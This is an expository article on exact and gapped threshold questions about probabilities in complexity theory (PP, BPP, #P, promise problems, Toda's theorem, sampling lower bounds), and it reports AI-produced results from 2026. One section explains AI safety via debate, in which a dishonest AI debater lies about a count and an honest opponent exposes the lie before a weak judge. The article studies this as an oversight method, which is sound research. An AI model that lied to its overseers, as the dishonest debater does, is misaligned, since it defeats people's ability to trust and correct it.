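# Exact and gapped questions about probabilities: complexity, interactive proofs and debate

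## Exact and gapped questions about a probability

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve them. Some of these problems concern a program that flips coins as it runs and then answers yes or no. The program is said to accept when it answers yes, and its acceptance probability is the fraction of all possible coin-flip sequences on which it accepts. Whether this probability exceeds 1/2 is an exact threshold question, which means the answer has to be right however close the probability is to 1/2. The question becomes gapped, and much easier, if the probability is guaranteed to be either at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. Anyone can then answer it, with little risk of error, by running the program a few hundred times and counting the yeses. Nobody knows an efficient method for the exact question, and such a method would also solve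 a great many other problems that look intractable.

The difference between exact and gapped questions also arises in research on supervising advanced AI systems. Some researchers propose having two AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge. The theory behind this proposal comes from complexity theory, where exact counting is a standard example of a problem whose answer a weak judge can check with help from a stronger party. But people's judgements about uncertain matters are not exact.

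### Where the smallest margin comes from

A program that flips m coins has 2^m equally likely sequences of flips. (If some runs use fewer flips, the programmer can add idle ones.) The acceptance probability is therefore a whole number divided by 2^m. It can equal 1/2 or 1/2 + 2^-m, but nothing in between. The margin is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For a threshold of 1/2, the smallest non-zero margin is 2^-m, which is 1/8 for three coins and less than one part in 10^30 for a hundred.

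A small logical formula makes this concrete:

(x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3)

Each variable is true or false, so there are eight assignments. Suppose a program picks one of them with three coin flips and accepts if it makes the formula true. If x2 is true, the first bracket holds and the second requires x3 to be true, while x1 can take either value, which gives two satisfying assignments. If x2 is false, the second bracket holds and the first requires x1 to be true, while x3 can take either value, which gives two more. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the acceptance probability is exactly 1/2. The answer to "is it above 1/2?" is therefore no, with a margin of zero. With one more satisfying assignment, the acceptance probability would be 5/8 and the answer would be yes.

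Anybody can check every assignment when a formula has only three variables. With a hundred variables, one formula may have 2^99 satisfying assignments and another 2^99 + 1. The right answers for these two formulas differ, but no feasible number of random samples would show the difference.

Probabilities that seem unrelated to logic puzzles have the same structure. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives the example of a network whose nodes each fail with probability 1/2, and asks for the probability that a path still connects the first node to the last. For n nodes, this is the number of surviving subnetworks with such a path divided by 2^n, so computing it exactly means counting those subnetworks.

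### PP, BPP and #P

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. Complexity theorists use this as their working definition of "efficient". The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is in NP because the assignment itself is the proof.

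A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. An efficient algorithm for the second problem therefore gives one for the first. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

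PP ("probabilistic polynomial time"), which John Gill defined in 1977, is the class of exact threshold questions. A problem is in PP if some polynomial-time randomised program accepts with probability above 1/2 on exactly the inputs whose answer is yes. The question "does this program accept with probability above 1/2?" is complete for PP.

Textbooks disagree about ties. Arora and Barak count an input as a yes when the probability is at least 1/2, which changes the answer for the running example from no to yes. The class stays the same, because a modified program can correct for the difference. It runs the original program and, if the original rejects, flips m + 1 more coins and accepts if they all come up heads. This raises the acceptance probability by at most 2^-(m+1), which is enough to lift a tie above 1/2 but, because of granularity, too little to lift a smaller probability above 1/2.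 In the running example, the probability rises from 1/2 to 17/32.

Running a randomised algorithm enough times solves any problem in PP to any fixed accuracy, but the number of runs needed may be exponential. It grows with the inverse square of the margin, which may be as small as 2^-m. Encyclopedia accounts sometimes describe PP by saying that the number of runs is bounded, which is true but makes the class sound practical. Lance Fortnow made this point in *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), calling PP "not much use as a probabilistic class" and suggesting that its name would better suit the related class BPP.

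BPP, for "bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time", is the class of problems for which some polynomial-time randomised algorithm gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Any constant strictly between 1/2 and 1 would define the same class, because repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error shrink exponentially with the number of repeats. If the definition required only a probability above 1/2, the class would be PP instead. An algorithm could then say yes with probability 1/2 + 2^-n on one input of length n and 1/2 - 2^-n on another and still meet the definition, though its answers would be too close to coin flips to be useful.

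PP contains both BPP and NP. It contains NP because a randomized algorithm can pick a random assignment to a formula, accept if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise accept with probability 1/2. The overall acceptance probability is exactly 1/2 if the formula has no satisfying assignment and above 1/2 if it has at least one. An efficient method for exact threshold questions would therefore give P = NP. The belief that no such method exists is well supported but unproved.

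The last class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), contains the functions that count the accepting coin-flip sequences of a polynomial-time computation. One such function counts the satisfying assignments of a formula, and its value on the running example is 4. Arora and Barak describe PP as the problem of computing the most significant bit of a #P function, and they state that all PP problems have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if all #P functions do. In this sense, deciding whether at least half of the sequences accept is as hard as counting the ones that do. Counting can also be hard when detection is easy. Deciding whether a directed graph contains a cycle takes linear time, but Arora and Barak show that a polynomial-time method for counting its simple cycles, those that visit no vertex twice, would again imply P = NP.

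### Why the gapped question needs a promise

The gapped question corresponds to BPP almost as the exact question corresponds to PP, but it does not fit BPP as defined above. *Lecture Notes 17* (Bun, 2023) shows where the attempt to fit it fails. Take as input a randomised program, an input for it and a time limit, and ask whether the program accepts within the limit with probability at least 2/3. The obvious algorithm runs the program once and copies its answer. This works if the program accepts with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. If the probability is 1/2, the right answer is no, and a BPP algorithm must give that answer at least two thirds of the time, but the copying algorithm gives it only half of the time. Repetition fixes that case, but not the case of a program that accepts with probability 2/3 - 2^-n, which a BPP algorithm must also handle because the definition covers every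 input.

The remedy is to use a promise problem, which consists of two disjoint sets of inputs, one for which the answer must be yes and one for which it must be no. Any answer is acceptable for other inputs. Even, Selman and Yacobi introduced the notion in 1984 as a "partial decision problem" in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, with code-breaking in mind. Goldreich, in *On Promise Problems (a survey in memory of Shimon Even)*, lists "gap problems", which capture the difficulty of approximation, among the later uses of promise problems.

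Promise-BPP is the class of promise problems that a polynomial-time randomised algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 whenever the promise holds. In Bun's standard example, the input is a Boolean circuit (a formula-like description of a computation) and a number p, and the promise is that the circuit accepts a random input with probability either at least p + 1/10 or at most p - 1/10. If p is 1/2, the two cases are at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Promise-BPP has complete problems of this kind, but nobody has found a complete problem for BPP itself. Kabanets, Rackoff and Cook use this contrast in *Efficiently approximable real-valued functions* to argue that approximating probabilities is the more natural notion to study.

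The running example has probability exactly 1/2, so it breaks the promise. An algorithm for the gapped question may answer yes or no on it, or change its answer from one run to the next, and still be correct. The algorithm doesn't have to detect the broken promise either. Checking whether a probability lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 would require comparing it with both numbers, and each comparison is an exact threshold question. The guarantee that an input satisfies the promise has to come from elsewhere, such as how someone constructed the input.

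### An unrelated "gap"

Complexity theorists also use "gap" to mean the number of a computation's accepting paths minus the number of its rejecting paths, as in Fortnow's survey *Counting Complexity*. Each path corresponds to one sequence of coin flips. GapP is the class of functions defined by such gaps, or equivalently the class of differences between two #P functions. Unlike counts, these values can be negative. The running example has four accepting paths and four rejecting paths, so its gap in this sense is 0.

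The acceptance probability equals 1/2 plus this difference divided by 2^(m+1), so a PP question asks whether the difference is positive. Every computation has such a difference, and its existence does not make the question easier. The gap in a gapped question is a guarantee that the probability does not fall in a certain range. Outside the name GapP, "gap" below always means this guarantee.

### Provers, debaters and the human judge

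An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between an untrusted prover, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, who can flip coins but has only polynomial time. Completeness (unrelated to completeness for a class) means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, with probability at least 2/3 in the usual definition. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim except with small probability, usually defined as at most 1/3. The verifier's acceptance probability therefore has a gap between true and false claims even if the question has none. For example, there are interactive proofs for exact claims such as "This formula has exactly four satisfying assignments."

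Debate adds a second prover, who argues against the first. Complexity theorists studied competing provers from the early 1980s, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using the idea to train AI systems. In their game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. For example, suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice may object that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue. The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim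 that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

To see how much such a game could achieve in principle, they replaced the person with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computation. A judge who works alone can then answer the questions in P, and a judge who checks one agent's evidence can answer those in NP. With a debate of polynomially many turns, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes exact counting. They illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are below a large number, and the same method works on the running example. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the formula has five satisfying assignments. She has to say how many of them have x1 false and how many have x1 true. The correct numbers are 1 and 3, so at least one of hers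 must be wrong. Suppose she gives 2 and 3. Bob challenges the 2, and Alice has to split it by the value of x2, where the correct numbers are 0 and 1. She gives 1 and 1, and Bob challenges the first of these. After a last split, by x3, she is left claiming that a particular assignment satisfies the formula, perhaps the one with all three variables false. The judge checks it and finds that "x1 or x2" fails. With m variables the debate takes m rounds, and the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check one assignment.

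A person is not a polynomial-time algorithm, and Irving and colleagues say that their complexity results are "analogies only". People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may lose track of a debate even if they could check each step on its own. The only experiment with measured results in the 2018 paper used an image classifier as the judge. It identified handwritten digits correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater picked the pixels. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any query in one step, rather than as a polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm with access to the oracle then represents written instructions that call for asking a person at certain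 points, and a good protocol requires few such queries.

Training an AI system requires someone to judge whether its output was good, and a person may be unable to do this for a long proof or a large change to a piece of software. Oversight researchers accept these idealisations because complexity theorists have spent decades studying a similar problem, in which a weak party must get reliable answers from strong parties it cannot trust. Complexity theory also lets researchers prove that a given set of rules would work, or find out what the proof has to assume.

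The original model makes the very strong assumption that Bob knows the correct numbers, which he needs to decide which half of a count to challenge. Nobody knows them when there are a hundred variables. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, object that the honest side in the 2018 framework may have to simulate exponentially many steps of computation, which limits where the framework is applicable.

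The counting debate also depends on exact arithmetic. The two halves must add up to the whole, so Alice's lie has to appear in at least one of them. Irving and colleagues note that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise. They suggest that when an argument rests on many pieces of weak evidence, debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its proponent has overstated it. They add that such debates would need testing, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

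## Why the exact question is PP-complete

The simplest PP-complete problem is to decide whether more than half of the 2^n assignments to a formula with n variables satisfy it. This problem is called MAJSAT, for "majority satisfiability". It belongs to PP because a program can pick an assignment with n coin flips and accept if the formula comes out true. The harder half of the completeness proof is showing that every problem in PP reduces to MAJSAT.

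In *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines* (1977), the paper that defined PP, John Gill proved that the exact question is PP-complete. Janos Simon had studied a closely related question in a 1975 doctoral thesis, *On Some Central Problems in Computational Complexity*. Simon's version compares a formula's number of satisfying assignments with a given number. A standard proof first reduces every problem in PP to Simon's version, then reduces Simon's version to Gill's.

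### From a computation to a formula

Every problem in PP has a program that solves it in the PP sense. Once the input is fixed, only the program's m coin flips can vary. Each step of the program changes a few bits of memory by a fixed rule, so a polynomial number of "and", "or" and "not" gates can reproduce the whole run. These gates form a Boolean circuit whose inputs are the coin flips and whose output is the program's answer. Building the circuit takes polynomial time, because the construction follows the program's rules without trying the 2^m sequences of flips.

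A circuit can compute a value once and use it in many places. A formula has to write the value out again each time, which could make it exponentially longer. The way round this is to give each gate a variable of its own and add clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's value. If g stands for "a and b", these clauses are enough:

(not g or a) and (not g or b) and (g or not a or not b)

The first two make g false unless a and b are both true, and the third makes g true when they are. Similar clauses work for "or" and "not" gates. The formula F joins the clauses for all the gates with one more clause that requires the output variable to be true.

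Once the coin flips are set, exactly one setting of the gate variables satisfies all the gate clauses, namely the gates' actual values. An accepting sequence of coin flips therefore extends to exactly one satisfying assignment of F, and a rejecting sequence extends to none, so F has as many satisfying assignments as there are accepting sequences. Complexity theorists call a reduction that preserves the count in this way parsimonious. Reductions between NP problems can do without this property, since they only have to preserve whether a solution exists. It is essential here because if one accepting sequence extended to three satisfying assignments and another to one, we could not tell from the total whether most sequences accept.

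The running example, (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3), has three coin flips and three gates, counting "not x2 or x3" as one gate. F then has six variables and 64 assignments, four of which satisfy it.

### Moving the threshold back to one half

F has the right number of satisfying assignments, N, but they make up the wrong fraction of all its assignments. The program accepts with probability above 1/2 when N is more than 2^(m-1). But with s gates, F has t = m + s variables, so a majority of its assignments is more than 2^(t-1). In the example, a majority would be more than 32 assignments, and F can have at most eight satisfying assignments, one for each sequence of flips. So far we have a question of Simon's kind, "does F have more than 2^(m-1) satisfying assignments?", and we still need one of Gill's.

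We can fix this by adding a known number of satisfying assignments. Let z be a new variable, called the selector, and let B, called the block, be a formula on the same t variables as F with exactly K satisfying assignments. The new formula G requires F to hold when z is true and B to hold when z is false. G has N + K satisfying assignments out of 2^(t+1) possible assignments, so a majority means more than 2^t. If we set K = 2^t - 2^(m-1), then N + K exceeds 2^t exactly when N exceeds 2^(m-1), which is the condition we wanted to test.

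B can be a single clause that is true when at least one of s + 1 chosen variables is false. Any s + 1 of the t variables will do. B fails only when all the chosen variables are true, which leaves m - 1 variables free, so it fails on exactly 2^(m-1) assignments. In the example, four variables are chosen, so B fails on four of the 64 assignments and holds on 60. G has seven variables and 128 assignments, of which 4 + 60 = 64 satisfy it. That is exactly half, so the answer is correctly no. With a fifth accepting sequence, 65 assignments would satisfy G, which is more than half.

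This completes the proof. We can also write G as a list of clauses by adding "or not z" to every clause of F and "or z" to B. Every clause except "B or z" then has at most four terms. That long clause matters because the one-half question becomes much easier when all the clauses are short.

A slightly more complex block handles any other threshold. Let B be true when the t variables, read as a binary number, are less than K. Exactly K assignments satisfy B, whatever K is, and a short formula can make the comparison digit by digit. With K = 2^t - k, the question "does F have more than k satisfying assignments?" becomes a majority question for any k. One half is a convention, and a threshold of 0.9 or one in a million gives the same class.

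### Bayesian networks

Threshold inference in Bayesian networks, a standard tool of statistics and AI, is also PP-complete. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with an arrow from each quantity to the ones that depend on it directly. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Threshold inference asks whether a given quantity is true with probability above q. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Michael Littman, Stephen Majercik and Toniann Pitassi connected the threshold version to majority satisfiability in *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2001), which is usually cited for the PP-completeness result.

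The reduction is short because a Boolean circuit is almost a Bayesian network. Each coin flip becomes a quantity with no incoming arrows and probability 1/2, and each gate becomes a quantity whose table contains only zeros and ones. The probability that the output is true is the circuit's acceptance probability. The question is also in PP, because a program can sample the quantities one by one, following the arrows, and accept if the quantity in question comes out true. Tables with entries such as 1/3 need a common denominator, after which the question is again whether a count exceeds a given number.

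Such networks are awkward because their parts can depend on the same variables. In the running example, each of the two brackets is true with probability 3/4, but both depend on x2. The probability that both are true is exactly 1/2, so the correct answer is no. Treating the brackets as independent would wrongly give 9/16, which is above 1/2. A large network may have thousands of these shared dependencies, and nobody has a method that always keeps track of them efficiently.

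Practical applications may not need such an exact answer, because people usually estimate the tables of a real network from data, and the estimates are rarely accurate to three decimal places. The theorem covers exact, unconditional probabilities, so approximate and conditional inference need separate treatment.

### One assignment among 2^100

A single formula captures the earlier argument that PP contains NP. Take any formula φ with n variables and N satisfying assignments, and a new variable z, and consider

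z or φ

All 2^n assignments to the other variables satisfy this formula when z is true, and N of them do when z is false. The fraction of all 2^(n+1) assignments that satisfy it is therefore (2^n + N)/2^(n+1), or 1/2 + N/2^(n+1), which exceeds 1/2 unless N is zero. For the running example, the fraction is 12/16.

Suppose φ has 100 variables and either no satisfying assignment or exactly one. The probability is then 1/2 or 1/2 + 2^-101, and one assignment among 2^100 decides the answer. Telling the two cases apart by sampling would take about 2^202 runs, the inverse square of the margin, or about 6 × 10^60. That is far more than brute force, which would check about 10^30 assignments.

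If a quarter of all assignments satisfy φ, by contrast, the probability is 5/8, and a few hundred samples will probably be enough to tell that it exceeds 1/2. The construction is hard only for formulas with few satisfying assignments, where the difficulty is finding one among all the possible assignments.

PP seems to go beyond NP, though. A satisfying assignment of φ is a short proof that "z or φ" is true with probability above one half. For formulas in general, nobody knows a comparably short proof that a majority of assignments satisfy them. Listing 2^99 + 1 satisfying assignments would prove it for a formula with 100 variables, but the list would be too long for anybody to read.

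### Ties and complements

The definition of PP counts a tie as a "no", which seems to cause a problem when we reverse a question. If more than half of the assignments satisfy φ, then fewer than half satisfy "not φ". But if exactly half satisfy φ, then exactly half also satisfy "not φ", and the answer to the majority question is no for both.

The selector can repair this because counts are whole numbers. N is at most 2^(n-1) exactly when "not φ" has at least 2^(n-1) satisfying assignments, that is, more than 2^(n-1) - 1. Whether it does is a question of Simon's kind, and a block with 2^(n-1) + 1 satisfying assignments turns it into a majority question. In the running example, "not φ" has four satisfying assignments and the block has five. The total is nine out of 16, so the answer to the reversed question is yes, which is correct because φ has no majority.

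PP is therefore closed under complement: swapping the yes and no answers of a problem in PP gives another problem in PP. The same adjustment by one moves ties to the "yes" side, as the extra coin flips did in Arora and Barak's version of the definition. Nobody has proved that NP is closed under complement, and most complexity theorists think it isn't, since there seems to be no short proof, in general, that a formula has no satisfying assignment. PP contains both the problems in NP and their complements.

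All of this relies on knowing the smallest possible step. A probability from another source, such as a person's judgement, need not have one.

### Recovering the exact count

Repeated yes-or-no answers about majorities are enough to find an exact count by binary search, even though a single answer seems to contain much less information than a count. Suppose an oracle answers any PP question in one step, and we want to find N, the number of assignments that satisfy φ. N lies between 0 and 2^n. We ask whether N is more than 2^(n-1), using the selector to turn the question into the right form, and discard the half of the range that the answer rules out. We then ask about the middle of the remaining range, and so on.

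In the running example, N is between 0 and 8. We first ask the PP oracle whether N is more than 4. It answers no, so N is between 0 and 4. We then ask whether N is more than 2, and then whether it is more than 3. Both answers are yes, so N is 4. In general, n + 1 questions are enough, which is 101 for a formula with a hundred variables. A #P oracle can also answer PP questions, by counting and comparing, so polynomial-time algorithms can solve exactly the same problems with either oracle.

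The search also depends on the oracle answering close calls correctly. To establish that N is 4, it has to rule out 3 and 5, and only the questions "more than 3?" and "more than 4?" do that. After the selector is applied, the second question is an exact tie and the first has the smallest possible margin. Every search includes at least one of these two kinds of question, and nearly all include both. With an oracle that was reliable only for margins of 0.1 or more, the search could place N only to within about a fifth of 2^n on either side. That gives a rough idea of the probability but leaves most of the digits of the count undetermined.

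### What Toda's theorem adds

An NP question is whether something exists. Other natural questions have a "there is" followed by a "for all". For example, a circuit is larger than it needs to be if there is a smaller circuit that gives the same output for all inputs. Nobody knows how to express this as an NP question. The polynomial hierarchy is the collection of all problems that can be stated with some fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all", followed by a polynomial-time check. NP is its first level.

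Seinosuke Toda proved in *PP is as Hard as the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (1991) that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy. His two-part proof shows that a single exact count is enough.

The first part replaces "is there a solution?" with "is the number of solutions odd?". It builds on a 1986 technique of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, which adds random conditions such as "an odd number of x2, x5 and x9 are true". Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions. If there were any solutions at the start, adding a suitable number of conditions has a reasonable chance of leaving exactly one, which is an odd number. If there were none, the number stays at zero, which is even. Toda showed how to repeat this through all the alternations while keeping the errors small. The result is a computation that turns a string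 of r random bits into a count. For most random strings, the count is odd if the right answer is yes and even if it is no.

We now need to know how many of the 2^r random strings give an odd count. Adding the counts does not help, because a large even count can outweigh a small odd one. Toda's second idea was to replace each count x with 3x^4 + 4x^3. If x is even, the result is a multiple of 4. If x is odd, it is one less than a multiple of 4 (x = 1 gives 7, and x = 3 gives 351). Repeating the replacement changes the 4 to 16, then to 256, and so on. After enough rounds, every even count has become a multiple of 2^(r+1), and every odd count has become one less than such a multiple. We can then add the new values for all the random strings and work out how many counts were odd from the last r + 1 binary digits of the total.

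This total is itself a #P function, because the sum of two counts is the number of ways to choose one of two computations and reach acceptance in it, and the product is the number of ways to run both and have both accept. So one query to a #P oracle answers the question. The answer here depends on the last digits of the count, which an estimate does not preserve.

Toda's theorem is the best reason to think that exact counting is strictly harder than NP. If P equalled NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, but nobody has shown that PP would collapse with it. If NP contained PP, a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could solve every problem in the hierarchy. The hierarchy would then collapse, which few complexity theorists expect. It would also collapse if PP equalled BPP, because BPP lies within its second level.

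### The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026

All of this evidence is conditional, because nobody has proved that polynomial memory allows more than polynomial time does, and a program can solve any problem in PP with polynomial memory by going through the coin-flip sequences one at a time and keeping a tally. The case for hardness rests on theorems like Toda's and on the fact that nobody has found a fast algorithm in decades. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced one result that supports this case and one that counts against it.

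The first is an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses with at most three terms each. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps, so if the hypothesis is true, a faster algorithm can only reduce the constant in the exponent.

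The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explained the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm solves SAT with clauses of any fixed length in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's model found its own algorithm on October 16, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have computer-checkable proofs in Lean. Researchers soon posted simpler arguments, and Cook reported another in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) at the end of November.

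The refutation extends to counting, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms both count satisfying assignments as well as detecting them. Either algorithm can therefore answer an exact threshold question about a formula with short clauses in subexponential time, whatever the threshold. One might have expected a subexponential algorithm for detection to come before one for counting.

But the gain is small and does not carry over to all of PP. The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the hidden constant, the factor is still about 0.97 for a million variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers already use.

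The larger obstacle is the gate variables. A program with m coin flips and s gates becomes a formula with m + s variables, and the new algorithm's running time depends on that total. If s is around m^2, the bound is far worse than the 2^m steps needed to try every sequence of flips. So the speed-up is useful only for computations that do very little work per coin flip. Fortnow makes the same point about NP, noting that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Getting subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), and the new bound is far larger than that.

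### The permanent

The other result is a lower bound for a counting problem, computing the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of picking one entry from each row and each column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added, and it has a fast algorithm. Valiant showed in 1979 that the permanent is #P-complete even when all the entries are 0 or 1, so a polynomial-time method for it would also answer every exact threshold question.

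Valiant also proposed studying algebraic circuits, which start from the matrix entries and constants and can only add and multiply. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that have small algebraic circuits, and it includes the determinant. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is the hardest polynomial in it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different, which means that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes the permanent.

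Scott Aaronson (2026) compared the bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for an n-by-n matrix has size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits have size about 2^n. If we ignore the hidden constant and take n = 1,000, Anthropic's bound is about three million operations, while the best known method needs about 2^1000. The theorem shows that circuit size grows faster than any polynomial, but how much faster remains open.

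The theorem also leaves open whether an ordinary computer could do better. An algebraic circuit for the permanent must be correct for all numbers, whereas counting only requires correct answers for zeros and ones. If someone found a fast ordinary algorithm for 0-1 matrices, we could imitate its logic with arithmetic, writing "a and b" as ab and "not a" as 1 - a, and get a small algebraic circuit that was correct on every 0-1 matrix. This would not contradict the theorem, since the circuit could be wrong for other matrices.

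Fortnow discusses this limit in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The closest counterpart for ordinary circuits is that #P functions have no circuits of polynomial size and depth O((log n)^2). VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this, and proving it would still be weaker than showing that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. One reason to suspect that algebraic circuits are weak is that a randomised algorithm can quickly test whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, while testing whether a very simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete.

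### What remains open about PP and BPP

Neither result settles whether PP has polynomial-time algorithms or equals BPP. The 3-SAT algorithm is much too slow to establish either, and the bound on the permanent applies to too narrow a kind of computation to rule them out. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ changed only slightly, from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and back up to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

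People disagree more about how soon a proof might come. A day after giving those figures, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow also believes that the classes differ, but wrote on December 3, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that no proof would come in his lifetime "by man or machine". Fortnow argues that a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and that nobody has a good approach to that. One reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research within months. That objection is reasonable, given how many predictions about open problems failed in 2026.

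A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for PP-complete problems, but it would not by itself separate PP from BPP, because it would not rule out polynomial-time randomised algorithms that solve NP problems with bounded error.

For gapped questions, most complexity theorists expect BPP to equal P, which would mean that randomness never makes an intractable yes-or-no problem tractable. Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that this follows if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of exponential size. The manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 include a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with only a logarithmic amount of memory, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The corresponding question for polynomial time is still open.

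## Which gaps make the question easy

### What sampling costs

Whether or not ordinary algorithms can always replace randomised ones, the randomised method for the gapped question is simple. Run the program k times with fresh coin flips, and answer yes if it accepts in more than half of the runs. If the margin is at least ε, the answer is wrong only when the fraction of acceptances misses the acceptance probability by ε or more. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the fraction falls short by that much with probability at most e^(-2ε²k), and the same bound holds for overshooting. To keep the chance of error below δ, we need e^(-2ε²k) ≤ δ, and taking logarithms gives

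k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a 1% chance of error, this comes to 231 runs at a margin of 0.1 and 23,026 runs at 0.01. At a margin of 2^-50 it is about 3 × 10^30 runs, which would take about 90 trillion years at a billion runs a second. Reducing the chance of error requires far fewer extra runs than reducing the margin. At a margin of 0.1, 1,037 runs are enough to make the chance of error one in a billion.

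Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* uses the name "naive sampler" for the version that reports an estimate of the probability. An estimate can be too high or too low, so the formula has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and the number of runs rises from 231 to 265. The formula has ε² because, after k runs, the observed fraction typically differs from the true probability by up to about 1/(2√k). A margin ten times smaller therefore needs a hundred times as many runs.

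The margin doesn't have to be constant. If it is 1/n² for inputs of length n, sampling takes on the order of n^4 runs, which is still polynomial. But an exponentially small gap doesn't make the question easier, because every exact question already has one. If a program flips m coins, its acceptance probability is a multiple of 2^-m, so we can move the threshold from 1/2 to 1/2 + 2^-(m+1) without changing any answer. Every possible acceptance probability is then at least 2^-(m+1) from the threshold. A gap of 2^-√m doesn't help in general either. We can add coins that the program flips but ignores until there are M = (m+1)² in total, and the same margin of 2^-(m+1) then equals 2^-√M.

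Someone who does not know the margin can keep sampling until the fraction is clearly above or below 1/2, applying a stricter standard as the runs accumulate. This takes roughly as many runs as they would need if they knew the margin. In the running example, the probability is exactly 1/2, so the sampling would probably never stop.

### Lower bounds on sampling

Choosing the coin-flip sequences cleverly does not help much. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, considered samplers that may choose each sequence based on earlier answers. Their proof, which they credit to an idea of Johan Håstad's, uses programs whose accepting sequences are a random set containing a fraction 1/2 + ε or 1/2 - ε of all sequences. Whichever sequences the sampler tries, the answers look almost like tosses of a slightly biased coin. In k tosses, such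 a coin lands mostly on its less likely side with probability at least a constant times e^(-4ε²k). When this happens, the sampler cannot tell that the tosses are misleading.

For the chance of error to be at most δ, k must therefore be at least about ln(1/δ)/(4ε²), with a constant inside the logarithm. Naive sampling achieves this bound up to a constant factor, and Goldreich conjectures that the lower bound can be improved. The bound applies as long as the sampler tries fewer than roughly the square root of the total number of sequences.

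At very small margins, sampling is slower than brute force, as in the earlier example of one assignment among 2^100. To see whether any other method beats brute force, suppose N bits are hidden in a black box, each query reveals one of them, and we want to know whether most are ones. According to *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, any method that is right with probability at least 2/3 needs a number of queries proportional to N, even on a quantum computer. If half of the bits are still unread, their total typically varies by about √N, which is much larger than a majority of one.

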